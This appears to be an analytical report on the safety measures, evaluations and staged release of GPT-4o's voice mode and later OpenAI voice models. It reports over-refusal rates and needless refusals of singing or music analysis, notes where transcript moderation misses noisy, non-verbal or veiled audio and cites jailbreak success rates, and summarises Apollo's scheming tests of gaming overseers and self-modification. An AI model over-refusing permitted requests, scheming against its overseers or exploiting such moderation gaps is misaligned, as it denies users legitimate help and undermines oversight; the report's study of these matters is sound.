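It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's refusal behavior in speech came from text training alone, because OpenAI also post-trained the model on audio and published no results for a version without that step. OpenAI did not assume that everything carries over from text to audio. For example, it says that further work must test whether GPT-4o's scores on written medical questions extend to audio.

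### One request, step by step

Because the model can fail to refuse, OpenAI added transcript moderation. A program transcribes both the user's speech and the model's, and OpenAI's existing text moderation classifier checks the transcripts for harmful language.

OpenAI has not published the exact order or timing of its checks. For the prescription question, the parts it describes suggest roughly this sequence:

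1. The user asks the question. GPT-4o receives the audio, and a separate program transcribes it.
2. The moderation classifier checks the transcript. If it finds a kind of harm that OpenAI has chosen to block, the system stops the reply.
3. If the request gets through, GPT-4o responds to the audio. Its training should lead it to refuse.
4. If it starts to explain how to forge a prescription, the system transcribes the reply, and the classifier checks that too.
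5. The voice classifier checks that the model is using the preset voice, and another filter checks for music. Neither judges what the words mean.

In the summary table of its system card, OpenAI says the moderation check blocks output for "certain high-severity categories", but in the body it says the check blocks a reply whenever the classifier detects potentially harmful language. The narrower version is more plausible, because the broader one would interrupt nurses asking about overdoses and novelists plotting a murder scene. If the narrower version is correct, the model's own refusal is the only protection against less severe harms, which may include the forged prescription.

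The benefit of the second layer depends on what it catches after the first has failed. If the model gives an unsafe answer to a share *u* of harmful requests, and moderation misses a share *m* of those answers, the share that reaches the user is

*u* × *m*

If *u* is 0.07, the worse of OpenAI's two published figures for speech, and *m* is 0.2, an invented value, then 1.4% of harmful requests would succeed. But *m* may be higher for the harmful answers the model gives than for harmful text in general, because veiled wording that gets past the model may also get past the moderation classifier. OpenAI published precision and recall for its voice classifier but not for transcript moderation.

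### What a transcript leaves out

The table shows which safeguards described by OpenAI could respond to each kind of sound in the model's reply, including sounds that a transcript captures poorly or not at all.

| Sound in the reply | What the transcript contains | Safeguard that could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | The full wording | Refusal, transcript moderation |
| A threatening or seductive tone | Only the words | Refusal |
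| A moan or a scream | Little or nothing | Refusal |
| A gunshot or other sound effect | Little or nothing | Refusal |
| A song | The lyrics without the tune | Refusal, text filters, music filter |
| The user's own voice | Only the words | Voice classifier |

OpenAI did not design its measures against erotic and violent speech to cover nonverbal sounds, such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It says in a footnote on its web page that there is "some evidence" that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects more generally, but gives no figures. The model's tendency to refuse was therefore the main defence against such sounds.

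The user's transcript can still help detect such a sound when the user asks for it in words. A request for the noise of a person being stabbed contains violent language, even though the reply would be wordless. If the model screams without being asked, neither transcript will show it.

In another footnote, OpenAI refers readers to its GPT-4 system card for how it handles disallowed content and develops its classifiers, but that account concerns text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a rubric for grading text. The grader decides whether a message is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content, then assigns it to a lettered class. Class A, for example, contains only an apology and a statement that the model cannot comply.

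OpenAI graded GPT-4o's spoken answers by running its "standard text rule-based classifier" on their transcripts, so the grades depend only on the words. OpenAI does not say whether that classifier uses this rubric.

Transcripts can also get the words wrong. *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI's current help page for the feature, warns that the transcript saved in a chat may not match what either side said, especially with overlapping speech, fast conversation or background noise. ChatGPT adds that transcript after the conversation, so a check that blocks speech in real time needs an earlier one, which would be prone to errors for the same reasons.

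### Erotic and violent speech

OpenAI placed an extra restriction on erotic and violent speech because it believed such material could be more evocative or harmful when spoken. For this restriction, the moderation classifier checks only the transcript of what the user says.

OpenAI again gives two versions of the rule. In the summary table, the system blocks the output if the prompt "contains erotic or violent language". In the body text, the classifier looks for requests for erotic or violent content. Suppose a woman says that her partner hit her last night and asks where she can find a shelter. She uses violent language but doesn't request violent content, so the system could block its answer under the first rule but should not under the second.

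Checking the user's words lets the system stop a reply before the model says anything. If it checked only the reply, the user might hear part of it first. But checking the request can miss a violent reply to a harmless request. For example, a mild request to continue a thriller may lead to a brutal scene.

The general check on the model's speech might not stop that scene. OpenAI lists six "higher severity" categories in its test results, including illegal sexual content and instructions for self-harm, but not ordinary violent fiction. If the general check blocks only these categories, the scene would get through unless the model declined to narrate it.

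OpenAI did not publish a separate test of its restriction on erotic and violent speech, so its results don't show how much of this material the check catches or how often it stops harmless conversations.

### Two conflicting sets of results

OpenAI published two sets of results for disallowed content in general. They disagree about unsafe answers, as described earlier, and also about over-refusal. The "not over-refuse" metric is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

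| Measure | PDF main table, text | PDF main table, speech | Web page and PDF appendix, text | Web page and PDF appendix, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In speech, the model therefore refused either 18% or 9% of the harmless requests. Those requests probably resembled forbidden ones, since few people would tolerate an assistant that refused even 9% of everyday questions.

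OpenAI does not explain the difference. A change in strictness alone does not account for it, because making a model stricter usually reduces unsafe answers but increases needless refusals, and the appendix figures are better on both measures. Including transcript moderation in only one of the tests would not account for it either, because extra blocking would not make the model fulfil more harmless requests. Easier prompts, a better checkpoint or a different grader could each have improved both figures.

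In the PDF's main table, the over-refusal row has a footnote about conversations that the system disconnects unnecessarily, so the lower over-refusal scores may count disconnections as well as refusals. That would not explain why the safety scores are also lower, and the footnote may be in the wrong place.

Both sets of scores support the claim that refusals carried over from text to speech, since speech scores within two points of text in each. But they give very different estimates of how often the model gave an unsafe spoken answer. A score that rounds to 1.0 means a failure rate of at most 0.5%, while 0.93 means about 7%, at least 13 times as high.

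Only the appendix breaks the results down by category. It compares the new voice model's text and speech results with the text results of the GPT-4o version already in use. Except for over-refusal, each figure is the share of answers that were not unsafe.

| Category | Existing GPT-4o, text | Voice model, text | Voice model, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
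| Illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The lowest safety score for speech is 0.98, for sexual content involving minors, where even one failure is serious. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so small differences in other categories may mean little. For example, the voice model scored 0.97 in text and 1.0 in speech on non-violent wrongdoing. With 100 prompts, that would be three failures against none, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also does not break down the lower set of results by type of request, so readers cannot tell which types produced the 7% of spoken answers that were unsafe.

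### What outside tests found

Independent results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to audio. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, measured how often they refused harmful requests taken from an earlier study of attacks on GPT-4o's voice mode. The October 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model refused 97.8% of them, and the December preview refused 99.4%. Three systems that transcribed the requests and passed the text to GPT-4o refused at similar rates, between 97.8% and 98.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53.3%.

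The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 180 requests. If that was the number, the October version refused 176 and the December version 179, a difference too small to establish an improvement. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have patched the weakness exposed by the earlier study's successful attacks, but this is a guess. Such a patch also may not stop new attacks.

Two other tests gave conflicting results on whether GPT-4o is slightly less safe in speech than in text. In *JALMBench* (2025), plain harmful requests succeeded 0.8% of the time in text and 3.3% in audio, whereas *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) found GPT-4o stricter with audio. The most effective deliberate attacks in *JALMBench* succeeded 74.4% of the time in text and 91.1% in audio. The model's resistance to plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a determined attacker, and most of its vulnerability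 to deliberate attacks already existed in text.

The evidence on needless refusals in the ChatGPT app is weaker. In *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "constant false positives". Such complaints show that some people found the filters intrusive, but not how common needless refusals were, because users who had no trouble had little reason to post.

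### Music and singing

A model that can produce almost any sound might reproduce a song from its training data. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could repeat material it had been trained on, but published no result. It then used four safeguards:

- It trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio.
- It adapted some of its text filters to work on spoken conversations.
- It built filters to detect and block output that contained music.
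- During the limited alpha, the first small release of Advanced Voice Mode, it instructed the model not to sing at all.

If the model speaks the lyrics of a recent hit, the words appear in a transcript, where a text filter could match them. A hummed tune has no words to match, so only a filter that examines sound, such as the music filter, can detect it.

A music filter can work without establishing who owns a tune, which would be difficult during a live conversation. But it may also block a centuries-old folk song or a lullaby the model has just made up. The instruction not to sing is broader still, since it applies to every song regardless of ownership.

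Willison (2024), a software developer writing on the day the system card appeared, understood the ban on singing as a way to stop the model from replicating copyrighted audio from its training, and said he was "really sad" about it. The restriction was noticeable because OpenAI had shown the model singing in its May 2024 demonstration. In Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, the reviewer asked for a lullaby and the model replied, "I can't sing or hum." It also declined to sing an opera or a rhyme.

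Training GPT-4o not to produce music may also have made it refuse some requests to analyse music. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* reports that the model sometimes said it could not analyse or classify the musical genre of a recording. Copyright gives no reason to refuse, because naming a genre does not reproduce any music. The researchers did not test whether the training caused these refusals.

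OpenAI kept limits on music after the alpha. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (2024) reported that the company had added filters to detect and refuse "some requests" for music or other copyrighted audio. That sounds narrower than a complete ban, but *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is great but I feel cheated*, a magazine article that survives in an undated copy, quotes an OpenAI help page that said voice conversations could not generate musical content, out of respect for creators' rights. It also says the feature still refused to sing.

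It is unclear whether or when OpenAI lifted the restriction, and its current help page does not mention singing or music. In the system card, OpenAI said it would track how well its music safeguards worked and refine them, but gave no measurements, so the filters' error rates are unknown.

### Spoken misinformation

Red teamers got the model to make false claims aloud, and OpenAI lists this among the risks for which its safeguards were still immature or in development.

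Transcript moderation is poorly suited to this problem. Suppose a user asks the model to say that a local polling station has closed. The sentence contains no sexual, violent or extremist language, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the station is open, which a classifier cannot determine from the words alone. The voice classifier would not flag the reply either, because the model would be using its preset voice. The user could record the reply and send it to voters, who would hear a calm, professional voice.

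OpenAI answered the red teamers' worry about emotional delivery with the persuasion study described earlier. In that study, the model's audio clips initially shifted stated party preference by 6.08%, and human-made clips shifted it by 7.82%. A week later, little of either effect remained (−0.72% and 1.19%, respectively).

These results are reassuring about how politically persuasive the model is compared with a human. But the red teamers had asked whether the same false claim is more convincing when the model speaks it than when a user reads it, and the results don't answer that. To test it, OpenAI would have had to give some people the text and others the recording, ideally in both a neutral and an emotional voice. Its existing ratings for text and voice can't be compared this way, because the text study measured opinions on political topics and the voice study measured party preference.

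In the meantime, OpenAI relied partly on its usage policies, which forbid intentionally deceiving others, and on monitoring to enforce them. Rules about intent make sense because a teacher may want the model to voice a conspiracy theory for a class to critique. But enforcement usually comes after a violation, when a false recording may already be circulating.

### Noise, echo and interruption

OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that safety was weaker with noise, echoes, poor recordings, and deliberate or accidental interruptions, but it gives no cause. One plausible cause is that noise makes a request sound less like the examples used to train the model to refuse. Noise also makes transcription harder, so it can weaken both the model's refusals and the check on the transcript. If a passing lorry drowns out one important word, the transcript may look harmless while GPT-4o still understands the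 question from the rest of the sentence. Only the model's refusal can then block the request, and noise may make that less reliable too. An interruption could also cut off a refusal, so that the model has to continue from an unfinished sentence.

OpenAI could have measured the effect of noise fairly easily by mixing traffic, echoes or other voices into its synthetic recordings of the safety prompts. It could have done this at several volumes and compared the refusal rates with those for the clean recordings. Interruptions are harder to test because their timing depends on what the model is saying, but a program could play the same cough or phrase one second into every reply. Both the 0.93 and the 1.0 come from synthetic speech that OpenAI does not describe as noisy, so without such tests they don't show how safely the model behaves in a moving car.

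GPT-Live still has difficulty with poor audio. OpenAI says that background noise and overlapping speech can affect what ChatGPT hears, and that the Live option is not yet optimised for conversations with several speakers. The company recommends headphones or a quieter room, which helps people who want the model to understand them but does not protect against someone who adds noise on purpose.

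## Deciding when to release: the delay and the staged rollout

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice mode on 13 May 2024 and released the text side of the model that day, but held back the voice mode. Its outside testers still had about six weeks of work left.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers get their first access |
| 13 May | OpenAI demonstrates the voice and releases GPT-4o with text and image input and text output |
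| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the first voice release, planned for late June, by a month |
| Late June | Outside testing of the voice mode ends |
| 30 July | A small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers gets Advanced Voice Mode |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| 24 September | OpenAI begins the wider release to paying users |
| October | Developers get access to the audio model |
| Later in the year | OpenAI adds video to the voice mode |

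OpenAI is the only source for the testing dates, and it does not give more precise ones. The announcements of 25 June and 30 July are easier to confirm because news sites reproduced OpenAI's posts on X.

Phase 3, with its improved safeguards, had probably begun by the demonstration on 13 May. OpenAI put the number of outside experts at more than 70 that day, and phases 1 and 2 had only 40 places between them. OpenAI also said it was extending red teamers' access from that day, and by August its total had passed 100.

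### The stated reasons for the delay

OpenAI announced on 25 June that it needed one more month "to reach our bar to launch", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024). It was still improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. These may not have been the only reasons, since the fuller quotation in Windows Central's *ChatGPT's Voice Mode won't launch on time* shows that OpenAI introduced the list with "For example".

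Much of the press attributed the delay to safety alone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode* (2024) gave OpenAI's line about refusing content as the reason. Bloomberg's story covered all three reasons, but BNN Bloomberg ran it under the headline *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues*, while the South China Morning Post gave the same story a headline about the film *Her*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024) went furthest, saying "It appears some safety issues cropped up during testing". It based this on OpenAI's statement and cited no finding.

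The red teamers' findings could plausibly have caused the delay, but none of these sources shows that they did. The inference rests mainly on the overlap in dates. Testers were trying the final candidates in the same weeks, and one of the main things they tested was whether the model refused what it should. If the first release had gone ahead in late June, OpenAI would have had almost no time between the last tests and the first customers.

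On 13 May, OpenAI said it still had to finish work on infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing audio, and in June it gave the same three reasons for the delay. The delay may therefore mean only that this work took longer than planned. A shortage of computing capacity could have caused it without any new safety finding. OpenAI did not mention the Sky dispute, which was also recent.

OpenAI gives no dates for the early and released models it compares, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the improvement came during the extra month.

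OpenAI accidentally released the voice mode to a few people during the delay. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) describes a Reddit user's video of the model telling a spooky story with thunder in the background, and notes that OpenAI had confirmed the mistake. The thunder was harmless, but it shows that this version could still produce sound effects.

### The formal release rule

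OpenAI had a written rule for releases in its Preparedness Framework, a document on how it tests for catastrophic risks. In 2024 the framework covered four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere, improve itself or acquire resources

OpenAI rates each category low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. A model's overall rating is the worst of the four:

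overall risk = max(cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, autonomy)

OpenAI may release a model only if its rating after safeguards is medium or below, and may continue developing it only if that rating is high or below.

GPT-4o scored low in three categories and barely reached medium for persuasion, so its overall rating was medium and the rule allowed its release. The medium score came from tests of its text, in which OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 cases. The voice mode rated low in the persuasion study described earlier, under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

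The rule can't explain why text came out in May and voice did not, because text passed despite having the worse rating.

OpenAI tested the other three categories only in text. It gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, and the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In another test, the model failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and operating independently, although it completed some of the steps. A model that fails at hacking in text is unlikely to succeed by voice. But for every category except persuasion, OpenAI's conclusion that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks" depends on the assumption that results in text also hold for voice.

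The rule did not cover most of what the red teamers were looking for. None of the four categories includes imitating users, identifying strangers by their voices, guessing speakers' religion or performing worse for some accents. These failures would not have changed GPT-4o's medium rating, however often they occurred.

For those risks, the standard was the "bar to launch" that OpenAI mentioned in June and has not defined. According to a safety update of 21 May (OpenAI, 2024), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from different parts of the company reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations. Company leaders make the final decision, and the board oversees them. Outsiders can check GPT-4o's published ratings against the framework, but they cannot check whether the voice mode met the bar to launch, because OpenAI has not said what it was.

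### The dispute over rushed testing

On 12 July 2024, between OpenAI's announcement of the delay and its release of the voice mode, the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to hurry the Preparedness tests to meet the May launch date. The article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," and that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

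An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that this was enough time to complete them. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready when the model arrived. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that the company would allow more time in future.

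The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because OpenAI would still have had something to launch if the newest model failed. But the plan could help only if the evaluators had time to notice a problem and the Safety Advisory Group had time to consider it, and the team had warned the group that its time would be short. OpenAI's launch post includes a scorecard marked as updated on Wednesday 8 May, and the launch was the following Monday.

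The hurry probably did not change the result. Even the critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, and its published scores for hacking and autonomy were very weak. They complained that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. Two former employees criticized OpenAI more broadly. William Saunders, who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before shipping dates. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

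All of this concerned the Preparedness tests and the company's general habits. The Post did not claim that anyone had hurried the outside red teamers, who had been at work for about ten weeks by 13 May and continued for roughly six more. But their longer schedule does not resolve the complaint, because they were mostly looking for other kinds of harm.

Held also argued that OpenAI had not released some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) repeated this defence the same day, and the dates support it. OpenAI waited 78 days after the text release before giving any subscribers the planned voice mode. It missed a publicly announced date, and Tom's Guide reported that some people cancelled their subscriptions over the wait. The Post's article appeared 17 days after OpenAI announced the delay, so the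 company was not reacting to it.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI was more patient with voice than with text. The extra month does not make up for the rushed week in May, because people were already using the text model by then. It is unclear how much of the month went into safety, since OpenAI was also working on capacity and usability.

### METR's and Apollo Research's assessments

METR and Apollo Research examined GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results could not have influenced the decision in May. OpenAI presents their work as an extra check on the risks of autonomous action.

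METR built a simple agent, a program that lets the model carry out a series of steps on a computer, and tested it on tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. It compared the results with those of people given different amounts of time. According to the PDF of the system card, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. OpenAI omits that conclusion from its web page.

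Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for abilities that a model would need for scheming, which Apollo defines as gaming the people or systems that oversee an AI to achieve a goal. Some of the 14 tasks required the model to realise that it could not succeed without modifying itself, and then do so. Others required it to create or exploit another party's false belief. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe but weak when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. However, Apollo had used basic agents and made only a modest effort to bring out the model's abilities, so a better-equipped agent might have done more.

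Both assessments are useful evidence about GPT-4o as an agent, but they focused on text and images, so they provide little evidence about whether the voice mode was ready for customers.

### From a small alpha to all paying users

OpenAI did not say how many people were in the 30 July alpha, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile* could not establish how OpenAI had chosen them. All subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. Moomoo (2024) reported that participants received instructions by email and a message in the app. They could choose among four preset voices, and the model had instructions not to sing.

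OpenAI planned to add users gradually and reach all Plus subscribers by autumn. Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice features in wider release* (2024) described this as a hope, and The Decoder's *OpenAI delays full rollout of ChatGPT's new voice mode until fall* said the timing depended on meeting safety and reliability standards. The wider release on 24 September met the target.

A staged release reduces the damage from an undiscovered fault. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If 5,000 alpha users hold 20 conversations each, they will have 100,000 conversations and encounter the fault about 10 times. If OpenAI had released the same product to 10 million people at once, the same use per person would have produced about 20,000 faults. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can observe a rare fault several times before most customers are exposed to it.

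In a staged rollout, somebody still has to notice the fault. A user who hears the assistant speak in their own voice is likely to report it. Few users would report a needless refusal, and a person whose recorded voice the model wrongly identifies may never find out.

The alpha could also have shown roughly how often the voice classifier ended conversations by mistake, which can't be worked out from its published precision alone. A count of disconnected conversations would have helped, but the system card doesn't give one.

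OpenAI published the card nine days after the alpha began, so the first users got the voice mode before they could read about its known weaknesses, including that it occasionally imitated users. That is hard to justify when the testing had ended a month earlier, although the group was small and the card came out almost seven weeks before the wider release. The public had less information about the text model, which had been in use for 87 days when the card appeared.

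Developers had to wait longer. On 8 August, OpenAI said outside testing of the developer version was still under way. Testing it separately made sense because developers can write their own system messages.

### What OpenAI published about later voice models

OpenAI's main publications on its 2026 voice models are less detailed than the GPT-4o system card, and comparable safety figures for the 2025 models are hard to find. Salama's post on the December 2025 updates includes measurements of transcription quality, which matter to developers but don't test for impersonation or privacy risks.

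The table compares the GPT-4o system card with two later publications. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers. The GPT-Live system card describes the successor to Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT.

| Published information | GPT-4o voice mode, August 2024 | GPT-Realtime-2, May 2026 | GPT-Live, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
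| Outside testers | More than 100 | None mentioned | Mentioned, no number |
| Testers' languages | 45 | None mentioned | "Across languages", no number |
| Stages of testing | Four phases | None mentioned | Three rounds |
| Rate of catching wrong voices | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy in refusing to name speakers | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy on questions about speakers' traits | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of accents | Yes, without separate scores | No | No |
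| Scores for harmful content | Yes | No | Yes |

In its post on GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI says that classifiers monitor live sessions and can stop a conversation that breaks the company's rules on harmful content. The post gives exact figures for improvements in reasoning and in following instructions, but it includes no safety measurements, such as an error rate for the classifiers.

OpenAI's account of GPT-Live's testing is more informative but inconsistent about who took part. OpenAI describes a team of internal and external red teamers in the system card but mentions only internal experts in the launch post. The testers began with a version that had no safety training, which gave the company a baseline, and completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They covered subjects including speaker identification, scams, childlike voices and audio distortions. The work on distortions is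 a welcome addition, because OpenAI had only anecdotes about noise and echoes in 2024. But the company says only that later rounds confirmed its safeguards were "robust", without reporting how often they failed.

The figures it does give compare GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with Advanced Voice Mode on difficult requests. Higher scores are better.

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, users' recordings | GPT-Live-1, users' recordings | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
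|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

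OpenAI built the first set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet responding ideally, and aimed the second at its models' likely weak points. The older mode's low scores therefore do not mean that it mishandled a quarter of all requests about illicit behaviour, and they can't show whether the mode had become more or less safe since 2024.

This choice of cases also favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. If a tester gives both models 100 requests that the first one failed, the first may fail all 100 again and the second about 5, though neither is safer overall. OpenAI's sets are clearly less skewed than that, since the old mode did well in several categories, but some of GPT-Live's advantage may still come from the selection.

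Testing with real recordings, from users who had agreed to share them, improves on the synthetic speech used in 2024. However, OpenAI says it transcribes the recordings before generating the model's responses, and does not make clear whether the model receives the audio or only the transcript. If the model receives only the transcript, the test leaves out the speaker's tone and everything else particular to voice. In the synthetic test, the model does receive audio.

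The release rule has also changed. For GPT-Live, OpenAI says it tracks three categories of risk, which are biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer lists persuasion, the only category in which it had tested GPT-4o's voice.

GPT-Live was also released differently, with no announced alpha for a small group of subscribers, although Willison had preview access for a few weeks. OpenAI began releasing the model to free and paying users worldwide on the date of its system card. Developers did not get access until 10 September, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. OpenAI has since listed a separate card for an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, on its *Deployment safety* page.
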